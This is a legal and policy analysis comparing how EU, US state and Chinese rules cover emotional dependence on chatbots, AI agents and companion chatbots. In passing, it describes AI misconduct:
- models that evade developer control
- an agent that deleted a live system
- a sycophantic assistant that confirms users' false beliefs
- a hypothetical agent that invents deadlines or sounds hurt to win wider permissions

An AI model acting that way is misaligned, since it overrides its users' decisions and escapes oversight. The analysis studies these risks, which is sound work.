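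The Code's methods would suit emotional dependence reasonably well. Providers can survey the public about a model's effects, including on vulnerable groups, and collect feedback from users after release. They must monitor the model inside their own products. For the four specified risks, they must set measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do, but for other risks they may use different criteria if such levels do not fit. For example, a provider could set a limit on the share of long-term users who say they have stopped seeing friends.

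But these methods apply only to risks that the provider has identified as systemic. A provider that leaves emotional dependence off its final list does not have to look for it. The provider must still describe how it drew up the list in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can then question how the list was made.

A change in the model can require a new assessment. A provider that deliberately retrains its model in a way that materially changes its tendencies, for instance by making it much more agreeable, must update the report before releasing the change. Giving the model access to new tools, which might include a memory feature, can also require an update.

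### The arguments over emotional dependence

The best argument for treating emotional dependence as a systemic risk is that dependence may grow as models become more capable. A stronger model can follow a longer conversation, make better use of stored details and respond more convincingly to a user's mood. If this makes people more dependent on the model, the risk is specific to advanced capabilities in the relevant sense. Hundreds of products may also use the same model, which would spread the risk across the value chain. Under the Code, providers should take a precautionary approach when scientific data are incomplete.

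A provider could reasonably argue that emotional dependence is a risk of certain products, and that assessing the most advanced models is a poor way to find it. A companion chatbot does not need advanced capabilities to attract devoted users, as ELIZA showed. The relationship also depends on features that the model's provider may not control, such as the character's personality and the app's notifications.

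Existing evidence does not show whether stronger models cause more emotional dependence than weaker ones. The ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues compared voices and topics, but not models of different strength. A better test would randomly assign adults to stronger or weaker models for several months, with the same interface and memory. Until someone runs such a trial, a provider could defend leaving emotional dependence off its final list of risks, but it would have more difficulty defending a failure to consider it at all, since the Code mentions public mental health.

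Emotional dependence could also come under harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks. The Code's description mentions influencing people over many turns of conversation in ways they cannot reasonably detect. But it also refers to "strategic" distortion and to "targeting" large populations, which suggests something like a propaganda campaign. An assistant that confirms a different false belief for each of a million users has no common message.

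### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use narrower definitions. Both laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later retraining by the developer. Most of the risk duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The enacted California text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, and the New York State Senate publishes the amended New York text.

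These large developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
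- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for most risk duties | The same |
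| Minimum harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same |
| Harm from a single incident | Not required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |

As passed in 2025, New York's law used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The governor then negotiated changes that replaced much of the text with California's. She signed the amendment in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier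 AI Models*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### A thousand injuries without an incident

The single-incident condition excludes harm spread across many users, however large the total. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and contributes to one serious injury a year for every million of them. This rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The total would be 1,000 injuries a year, twenty times the threshold of 50. But each injury would follow a different person's conversations, so the injuries would not form a single incident and would not count as a catastrophic risk under either law.

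A lawyer might argue that all the injuries came from one event, such as the release of an update that made the chatbot more sycophantic, but this would probably fail. A court might consider the argument because neither law defines "incident" on its own. However, the model must also have done something on a specified list. Agreeing with someone's delusion is not a cyberattack or an escape from human control, and encouraging suicide is not among the crimes listed.

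Removing the single-incident condition would not be enough. An earlier draft of SB 53 referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Months of similar conversations look more like a course of conduct than an incident. But the draft also required a "dangerous capability", and comforting a user late at night probably would not count as one.

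### Why these laws concentrate on extreme risks

The strongest reason to start with extreme risks is that nobody can correct a mistake after an engineered pandemic. A regulator that notices dependence among a chatbot's early users can still act before most of the harm occurs. Someone injured by a chatbot can also sue, whereas no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. This argument holds only if somebody looks for dependence, which these state laws do not require.

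There are also practical reasons for using computing thresholds. In SB 53, California's legislators say they want to warn the public of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. They acknowledge that less advanced models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need another law. With a computing threshold, a company can tell before training a model whether the law will apply. When officials review California's thresholds each year, they must consider how easily outsiders could check which companies are covered.

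A longer list of risks would also make compliance more expensive and less predictable. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, some participants in the drafting of the EU's Code wanted to concentrate on extreme risks, while others wanted equal attention to harms that already affect vulnerable people. The compromise was a short compulsory list and a broader search for other risks.

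According to the paper, legislators can reasonably limit duties to a few large models for such reasons, but the AI Act should not build that limit into its definition of systemic risk, as if other models could not cause widespread harm. Image generators well behind the frontier have already produced sexual images of people without their consent. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by selecting services by size and then requiring an assessment of their effects. Its preamble mentions behavioural addiction as one such effect.

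This criticism is persuasive. A legislator can require assessments from only the largest developers without limiting those assessments to frontier capabilities. A large developer's assessment could then cover emotional dependence, even if smaller models cause just as much of it. The requirement would still leave out most companion apps, because their providers usually do not develop frontier models.

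The US definitions may be slow to change. California's annual review covers which models and developers the law regulates, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office can recommend any change to the state's law in annual reports that begin in 2028. The duties in New York's law add to those in other laws, so its narrow definition does not protect a company from liability for an individual injury.

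### Case A: a general assistant used for six months

If the assistant in Case A is one of the leading products, its model very probably exceeds all the computing thresholds. In the EU, its provider would have to assess the four specified risks and search for others. A good test for harmful manipulation might include long conversations and reveal that the model readily confirms false beliefs. A narrower test that only measured whether the model can change people's political opinions would miss this problem.

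One advantage of Case A over Case B is that the same company usually provides both the model and the product. That company has the conversation logs, and the Code requires it to monitor the model inside its own assistant. But this monitoring is for risks the company has identified as systemic, so the user's growing dependence could go unexamined in the logs.

The Code's incident rules are more promising because they apply to harm to one person. If the user's false belief develops into a serious mental illness, and the provider establishes or reasonably suspects that its model contributed, even indirectly, the provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is 10 days for a death. The report must describe the chain of events and include any related patterns found through monitoring, which suits gradual harm better than a search for one bad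 reply.

Providers also have to look for incidents in news reports, social media posts and research, but they do not have to report emotional dependence that never becomes serious harm.

If the assistant in Case A is ChatGPT, the Digital Services Act could affect which of its risks are assessed under the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act lets regulators presume that a model inside a service designated under the Digital Services Act meets the AI Act's corresponding duties on systemic risk, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. If OpenAI's assessment under the Digital Services Act covered only search, and OpenAI relied on it under the AI Act, the conversations in Case A might go unassessed under both laws.

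Under the California and New York laws, nothing that happens to this user counts towards a catastrophic risk. The developer must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It might state, for example, that the model is not intended for therapy, but would not have to find out how many people use it for therapy.

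## AI agents: a category most statutes do not define

The EU AI Act does not define an "agent", and no US state appears to have enacted a definition either. China published one in May 2026, but in a policy document that imposes no direct duties on companies. The personal agent in Case C therefore falls under rules written for AI systems, models or chatbots. Some of these rules apply to it from the first day, but they do not require anyone to notice when its user stops making decisions.

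### The features of an agent

"AI agent" usually refers to a system with some combination of memory, planning, the use of tools such as a web browser, the ability to change things outside the conversation, and autonomy, meaning that it acts without approval at each step. Nannini and colleagues give a similar list, but with the ability to adjust to results instead of memory.

A product can gain these features one at a time. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about household bills, and updates it every month:

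- In January it starts to remember which companies the user pays.
- In February it gets a tool for reading the user's email.
- In March it learns to plan. If the user asks it to cut costs, it lists the contracts, compares prices and drafts cancellation letters.
- In April it can send the letters and pay bills, once the user presses a button to approve each one.
- In May the company removes the button for payments under €50.

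The user sees the same chat window throughout. Most people would call the product a chatbot in January and an agent in May, but they might disagree about when it changed. Email access puts the user's privacy at risk from February, and payments can cost the user money from April. The May update removes the person most likely to notice a mistake, although it adds no new skill.

Experts use more than one term for such products. The OECD distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", according to *SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a proposed law on agents. In the OECD's usage, AI agents act on their environment with some autonomy, while agentic AI generally means several agents that coordinate over long periods with little supervision. The product in Case C could be either, and its user would probably not know which.

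### Why the European Commission sees no need for a new category

The European Commission says in its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents "are not a separate category" because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover" them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and its interface usually makes it an AI system. The bans on manipulation, the duty to disclose AI and the high-risk rules can therefore all apply to agents.

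One good reason for this approach is that a single category for agents would group very different risks together. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same basic design can rank job applicants or summarise meeting notes. The first use is high-risk, while the second needs little more than disclosure. Another reason is that a new category would need a boundary, and the company with the bill-paying chatbot could stay on the less regulated side by keeping one approval button.

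The European Commission describes its views as "only preliminary", and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

### Rules that apply but fit poorly

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents, but they object that its duties were written for systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings at the time. Most of the duties they examine apply only to high-risk systems, and so take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

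The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, but testing accuracy requires a correct answer to compare against. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to balance speed against fairness, and reasonable people would disagree about the right result. The Act also requires robustness, which suits agents better, but the Act mainly suggests technical remedies such as backup systems. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that shifting objectives and harms from extended use remain "largely out of scope".

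This may go slightly too far, because the risk-management duty in Article 9 continues after release. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, but a spending limit and a monthly summary of everything the agent did are both design choices. A regulator could therefore ask for both under the existing text.

The rules on human oversight are harder to apply to agents. A high-risk system must have a "stop" button or a similar way to halt it in a safe state, but stopping an agent after it has sent an angry email or transferred money does not reverse either action. Providers must also build in oversight measures or specify them for deployers, who use the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to carry out complex ones. In Case C the user is a private individual, and the Act exempts purely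 personal use from deployers' duties.

Logs help only if someone can tell an important change from ordinary variation. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an agent after its first assessment:

| Change | Example | Does it need a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned adaptation | Choosing among tools that the provider has tested and documented | No |
| Continued training | Updating the model with data from users | Possibly, if the first assessment did not cover it |
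| Unplanned drift | Stored memories gradually change what the agent does | Hard to say, because no single event marks the change |

To address drift, they recommend saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, comparing its behaviour with that of the version the provider assessed, and reassessing it once the difference passes a set threshold. They conclude that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace. They wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so this conclusion now describes a future obligation. It would also have little effect in Case C, because they do not class personal assistants that handle email and travel as high-risk.

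Two other EU safety laws would not require the provider in Case C to check in advance whether its agent harms people when it works normally. Nannini and colleagues think the General Product Safety Regulation probably excludes software that is not part of a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act covers such software, but it protects systems from attack.

### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued Implementation Opinions on agents. The Opinions, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Before this, Chinese publications used several terms for agents. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) explains that some, such as *dàilǐ*, suggest acting on another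 person's behalf, while others emphasise independence. The Opinions use *zhìnéngtǐ*, one of the terms that emphasise independence.

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official named three risks: privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. The Opinions add others, including fraud, automated attacks, and addiction or emotional dependence among children and the elderly.

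For Case C, the most relevant part of the Opinions is the call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make alone. The Opinions also say that users should keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and have the final say over them. This addresses the transfer of choices from user to agent more directly than the EU Act does, but having the final say does not help much if the user no longer checks what the agent does.

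The Opinions are policy and do not bind companies as a regulation would. They set no penalties, and much of the text directs officials to "study" or "explore" something. They also promote the use of agents in 19 areas, one of which includes bill payment, so Chinese policy encourages part of what happens in Case C.

Supervision would depend on how an agent is used. Sensitive sectors could face filing requirements, tests and product recalls, while entertainment and office work would rely mainly on companies' self-assessment and industry rules. An email agent would probably count as office work, but an agent with access to a bank account is harder to place. DigiChina notes that binding Chinese rules on generative AI and recommendation algorithms can still apply to an agent that uses those technologies.

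### California's failed definition

In October 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* listed agents among the topics only starting to emerge in US state legislatures. California later came close to defining them when its Senate voted 39 to 0 for SB 1106, a bill on "agentic artificial intelligence".

The June 2026 version covered only AI that was "stochastic" (partly random in its output) and could plan, act and reach beyond its own network. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that a system able to carry out tasks and use outside services could escape the definition because it lacked the third ability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the wording was "neither simple nor broad". It argued that legislators can narrow a broad definition for a particular law more easily than widen a narrow one. Other laws also tend to borrow such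 definitions quickly. For example, California's definition of AI appeared in 13 parts of the state's codes within eighteen months of taking effect.

The replacement dropped "stochastic" and no longer made reaching beyond the network a separate requirement. It still required a system to plan, to act in the world, and to adjust its own behaviour "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". In April, when the bill-paying chatbot waited for approval, it would arguably still have fallen outside the definition, even if its users approved without reading. The new text was also unfinished, as its last example of acting in the world, "operating outside its own", was missing a noun.

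The Center for AI and Digital Policy said SB 1106 would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI. A committee held the bill on 13 August, according to GovBuddy's bill tracker (*SB 1106*, 2026), and California's legislative session ended on 31 August (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, 2026).

The bill's failure made little difference to people like the user in Case C, because the bill would have given companies no new duty to assess their products. It would have required one state office to consider agents in its recommendations on threats to infrastructure, and another to list the agents that state agencies use.

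### Harms from long delegation

People notice some agent failures immediately and can investigate them. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon that deleted a live system in December 2025, triggering a 13-hour outage. Delegating to agents for long periods can also cause harm without an obvious failure.

An agent's small errors can add up, as they did in an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money overall. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Its success in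 one office was therefore poor evidence of how it would do in another, where different people were trying to get things from it.

A household agent that takes 30 actions a day and gets 99% of them right will make about eight mistakes in four weeks (30 × 28 × 0.01 = 8.4). These may do no harm if they are unrelated, but one mistake can also lead to others. For example, if the agent wrongly files an insurance bill as a duplicate and stores that conclusion in its memory, it may ignore every reminder until the policy lapses. A test that scores each action separately would give 99% in either case, because it doesn't measure whether the mistakes are connected.

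An agent can also drift from what its user wants. In Case C, the user might approve a polite refusal to a work dinner, and the agent might then infer that she dislikes evening events and start declining invitations from friends. Her wishes may also change while the agent keeps following the old ones. Nannini and colleagues cite a study of multi-agent systems that found that drift is measurable but does not progress steadily, so existing monitoring may miss it.

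The gradual transfer of choices is different because it can happen even if the agent makes no mistakes. Delegation is often sensible, and many people never check their accountant's work. Delegation becomes a problem when the user can no longer judge or reverse the agent's decisions, for instance because she no longer knows what she pays for or whom she has turned down. The legal papers do not measure how often this happens with personal agents.

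### Case C over several weeks

The agent's role changes greatly in Case C, but its legal duties change much less.

| Stage | What the agent does | Main EU disclosure duty | What China's Opinions would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Sorts messages and reminds the user of bills | Tell the user that it is AI | Let the user know what it does alone |
| Middle | Answers messages and pays bills | Also tell the people it contacts that it is AI, and for whom it acts | Stay within the user's authorisation |
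| Late | Makes choices that nobody reviews | Nothing new | Leave the final decision to the user |

The EU ties its reminders to steps such as requests for authorisation, so users get fewer reminders as they delegate more to the agent, which by the last stage no longer requests authorisation.

The ban on manipulation is difficult to apply at that stage because it protects people's decisions from distortion, and this user is no longer making the decisions. It might apply earlier if the agent used a manipulative technique to obtain wider permissions, such as inventing an urgent deadline so that the user approves all future payments at once.

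If the agent counted as high-risk under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, its provider might have to consider how a lapse in the user's insurance could endanger her health. Wasted money or a neglected friendship would be harder to include among the risks the provider must consider.

Privacy and security law impose more specific limits. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft EU cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that would be allowed to read messages but not to send or delete them. This would limit the damage if someone hijacked the agent, but the user in Case C wants hers to send messages. EU law also protects the confidentiality of communications, which matters to everyone who writes to her. These rules govern access to her email but do not address who makes her decisions.

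The model's provider may also have to assess "loss of control" under the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Code, providers should consider how a model behaves as part of an agent, so a long test could reveal drift. However, this user can still switch the agent off, so her situation probably does not count as loss of control under the Code.

The agent's provider may already have the most useful evidence. It could measure the share of the agent's proposals that a user opens, changes or rejects. If that share fell from 60% in the first week to 2% in the eighth, the agent could show a summary of recent decisions and ask which ones the user wants to go back to making. A low share might only mean that the user trusts the agent with good reason, so it would justify a check but wouldn't prove harm. None of the EU, Chinese or Californian texts on agents specifically requires a provider to measure this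 share.

### The same agent with a friendly persona

If the provider gives the agent a name, a warm voice and a habit of asking about the user's day, the way the agent talks may bring it under other legal categories, even though it still handles her email and bank account.

| Part of the product | Possible category | What the rules focus on |
|---|---|---|
| Email and payments | AI system; software under privacy and security law | Disclosure, access to data, hijacking |
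| Friendly conversation | AI companion in EU guidance; companion chatbot in some US states; human-like interaction service in China | Reminders, emotional dependence, protection of children |
| Underlying model | General-purpose model, possibly with systemic risk | Dangerous capabilities |

The user's age also matters. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York will prohibit a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots' interactions with people under 18, and that California will require chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits. The user in Case C is an adult, so these protections would not cover her even if the persona made the agent a companion chatbot.

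Dividing the product this way can hide a harm that arises from two parts together. Suppose the agent sounds hurt whenever the user questions a payment, so she stops questioning them. A security test would show that she authorised the payments. A test of the conversation might show a mildly emotional reply and no sign of a crisis. Someone would have to compare the agent's replies with the payments she stopped questioning to find the problem.

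China's Opinions come closest to addressing this product as a whole, because they cover both an agent's authority to act and the emotional dependence it may create. But their warning about dependence mentions only children and the elderly, so it may not cover this user either.

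## Chatbots and companion chatbots in US state law

Several US states have written laws for chatbots. Some cover only companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, while others cover almost any chatbot that holds conversations with the public. An agent with a friendly persona could fall under either kind of law. The duties mostly concern suicide and protecting children, and they require little of a company whose adult users gradually become dependent or deluded.

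### Twelve states

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Fenwick, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*), and California's followed in January 2026. Hawaii's is also in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington begin to apply in 2027.

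Other counts differ because they cover a different category of law. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists enacted laws in fifteen states, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah because it also includes laws on ordinary chatbots and mental health chatbots. California then passed SB 1119, which became final on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026), but the number of states with companion chatbot laws remains twelve because California already had one.

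All these laws place their duties on the operator, the organisation that makes the chatbot available to users, even if another company built the underlying model. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, consider scope the most important difference between the laws.

### California: what a chatbot is capable of

California's SB 243 covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like traits and "being able to sustain a relationship" over repeated conversations.

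The words "capable of" make the definition depend on what a chatbot can do, rather than how people use it. A chatbot would qualify even if 95% of its users only asked it about spreadsheets, as long as it could provide companionship to the other 5%. The operator's intentions do not matter either. The definition does not mention design, although Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* describes covered chatbots as "designed to engage users" in ways that can meet their social or emotional needs.

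The word "including" is harder to interpret. If human-like features and a lasting relationship are only examples of how a chatbot can meet social needs, a chatbot with no memory could qualify by comforting someone for a single evening. If they are requirements, a chatbot needs both, because the law joins them with "and". Perkins Coie takes this narrower view and concludes that the law doesn't cover a chatbot unless it sustains a relationship.

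SB 243 does not define "sustain a relationship". Memory that carries details from one conversation to the next would be good evidence that a chatbot does this, but a chatbot without it could also sustain a relationship if the user returned to the same long conversation every evening. A language-tutoring chatbot that remembers a student's mistakes has a relationship with the student in some sense, though perhaps not one that meets a social need.

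VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warn in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the definition may include website chatbots and virtual assistants with harmless purposes. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) raises the same concern about Washington State's law, which uses similar wording. A shop that gives its chatbot a personality to build customer loyalty could count as operating a companion chatbot.

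### New York: how a chatbot behaves

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by:

- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage the user to continue
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user
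- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

New York's law joins the three behaviours with "and", so a system must show all of them. An app that never asks an unprompted emotional question is therefore not an AI companion there, even if it remembers everything and discusses a user's marriage for months. An operator could avoid the law by removing those questions, even if its users remained just as attached.

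It is also unclear when a question counts as unprompted. If a user mentions a bad day and the chatbot asks how she is coping, the question follows from her message but arguably goes beyond a direct response to it.

Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, classify New York's definition as behaviour-based. That is mostly right, but the statute also includes the words "designed to", so the provider of a general assistant could argue that it designed the assistant's memory for convenience and never meant to simulate a relationship.

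### The GUARD Act: from design to behaviour

Congress is considering a bill that would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) treats the bill as the main example of defining chatbots by intent, meaning by what a company designs or markets them to do. That description was accurate for the version introduced in October 2025, which covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication.

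The Senate Judiciary Committee has since replaced that definition. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) reported in May 2026, a chatbot is an AI companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction in either of two ways. The first is to persistently express affection or engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is to present a lasting persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The bill's definition now depends on behaviour, like the one in New York's law, but a chatbot needs to meet only one of the bill's two conditions.

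The digital rights group EFF objected that the original definition would "easily sweep in general-purpose tools like ChatGPT". It accepts that the bill is now narrower, but still sees serious problems for privacy, online speech and parental choice. The new text may be broader than it looks, because whether it covers a chatbot depends partly on what the user says. If a teenager tells a general assistant about her parents' divorce and it replies warmly, the provider might struggle to show that the exchange was not a simulated emotional interaction.

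Senator Hawley's office reports that the committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The full Senate had not yet voted on it in late June. According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, the House has passed a separate package, the KIDS Act. Zweifel-Keegan describes its chatbot provisions as similar to those in many states, with disclosure, mental health safeguards and breaks after three hours.

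### Colorado and the broader conversational laws

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act covers AI systems that are open to the general public and "primarily" simulate human conversation through text, images or sound, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The Act does not require a relationship. Tobey and colleagues group Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska with Colorado, but Eichen and Leong leave out Connecticut.

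The provider of a general assistant might argue that its product primarily completes tasks and only uses conversation as an interface. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, since the assistant does everything through conversation. The law firm Seyfarth reads the act as aimed at general-purpose services for consumers.

Gluck and Fryc found bills in Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts covering any automated system that simulates conversation, whether or not it uses AI. Such a definition would presumably include ELIZA, and they point out that it may also include old customer service tools that follow a script.

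### Exclusions

Legislators narrow these definitions by listing excluded products. The exclusions in California, New York and the GUARD Act differ in ways that affect general assistants.

| Product | California's SB 243 | New York | GUARD Act (May 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Excluded if used only for that | Excluded if used solely for that | Excluded if the bot cannot go beyond a narrow purpose |
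| Productivity and research | Excluded if used only for business operations, analysis of source information, internal research or technical help | Excluded if "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, or used solely inside a business | The same narrow-purpose test |
| Video games | Excluded if the bot can discuss only the game, and not mental health, self-harm or sex | No specific exclusion | The same narrow-purpose test |
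| Voice assistants | Excluded if they are stand-alone devices that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion | No specific exclusion | No specific exclusion |

California's "only" and New York's "primarily" lead to different results. A general assistant that someone uses both for writing reports and for comfort is not used only for productivity, so it cannot rely on California's exclusion. But its provider could plausibly say that it designed and marketed the assistant primarily for efficiency and research, which would exempt the assistant in New York.

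The Future of Privacy Forum notes that chatbots often serve several purposes, and that many bills do not specify whether an exclusion depends on the chatbot's main purpose. A bank's chatbot might answer questions about fees and also let a lonely customer talk about her late husband. If nobody restricts its topics, it is hard to say whether the bank uses it only for customer service.

California added most of its exclusions late. In July 2025 its bill excluded only customer service bots, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Colorado's list also grew as the bill progressed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed to exclude features within other software if they were not designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence. The feature also must not be "a conversational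 artificial intelligence service", which is circular because the exclusion is part of that term's definition.

### Whether a general assistant is covered

The assistant in Case A has memory, a conversational style and a user who discusses personal problems with it. Its legal status still varies.

| Definition | Main difficulty | Likely result for Case A |
|---|---|---|
| California: capable of meeting social needs | Whether memory amounts to sustaining a relationship | Probably covered |
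| New York: three behaviours together | Unprompted emotional questions, and the exclusion for efficiency and research tools | Uncertain |
| GUARD Act, 2025 text: designed to simulate companionship | Proving the purpose of the design | Uncertain |
| GUARD Act, 2026 text: relationship-like behaviour | Whether a warm reply simulates emotional interaction | Possibly covered |
| Colorado: primarily simulates conversation | Whether the assistant is mainly a tool for tasks | Probably covered |

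The GUARD Act would restrict access only for minors, so it would have little effect on this adult even if its definition covered the assistant.

California's approach is the best of these at covering products that people use for companionship even when the provider states a different purpose, but it also covers many harmless assistants. New York's approach gives companies clearer conditions to check but is easier to avoid. A capability test is less of a burden if the duties it triggers are light, as they are for adults in SB 243.

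### ChatGPT as a companion for British teenagers

A 2025 UK survey suggests that a law limited to dedicated companion apps would miss most teenage use. Andrew McStay and Vian Bakir screened 1,279 teenagers aged 13 to 18 and found that 1,009 (79%) had used an AI companion (McStay, 2026, *Intimate Functionality*). Of those users, 78% used ChatGPT.

Their main reason for using AI companions was to get advice, and only about 5% mentioned romance or sex. A third used a companion on most days, and just over half had confided something serious or important to one at least once. Two-thirds thought AI had no effect on their friendships. McStay estimates that about 70 of the 1,009 (7%) were withdrawing into relationships with AI companions. Just over half believed that AI companions could genuinely think, and nearly a quarter did not accept that AI cannot feel.

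These results depend on what counts as a companion. Advice can mean help with a revision timetable as well as with a family crisis, so the 79% does not mean that four in five British teenagers have a relationship like the one in Case B. The effects on friendships are also self-reported. But the survey is good evidence that many teenagers use a general assistant for serious personal matters, without needing a product sold for that purpose.

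The UK government announced in June 2026 that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on chatbots more widely. It has not defined the second term. If the term means sexual role-play, the restriction will not cover an assistant that a teenager treats as a confidant. If it includes emotional support, legislators will have to explain how an intimate reply differs from a kind one. McStay, who chaired a group that wrote a technical standard on simulated empathy, thinks that distinction is extraordinarily hard to write into a statute and easy for a well-funded company to dispute.

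### The harms that the duties name

Once a chatbot is covered, the twelve state laws focus on a fairly short list of problems.

| Problem | Who is protected | Typical duty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking the chatbot for a person | Everyone | Disclose that it is AI |
| Suicide and self-harm | Everyone | Detect signs in what the user writes and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Sexual content | Minors, in most states | Take reasonable measures to block it |
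| Emotional dependence and manipulation | Minors, in many states | Avoid rewards for longer use, or replies that encourage dependence |
| Posing as a professional | Usually everyone, in several states | Do not present the chatbot as a licensed therapist or similar professional |

Tobey and colleagues found crisis protocols in all twelve laws, which often make them a condition of offering the chatbot. Some laws also cover severe emotional crises or violence towards others. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. These duties could help the meal-planner user described earlier if she wrote that she was starving herself, but they would do less if she only asked for smaller portions each week.

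Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, operators must use clinical expertise to decide how to respond if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number. This is one of the few duties that depend on how a conversation develops. The Future of Privacy Forum describes most safeguards proposed in 2026 as reactive, because they begin when a user expresses distress.

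All the laws except New York's and Rhode Island's had extra duties for minors when Tobey and colleagues compared them. New York has since enacted the separate ban on unsafe features that Levy described. The duties elsewhere vary considerably:

- California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and direct suggestions that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. It does not mention dependence, and its wording does not clearly cover a written romance.
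- Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", including imitating a romantic partnership or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. Gluck and Fryc mark it as the only enacted law in their tracker that addresses sycophancy.
- Colorado requires reasonable measures against replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. It also bans points and similar rewards for longer use.
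- Connecticut forbids operators to offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

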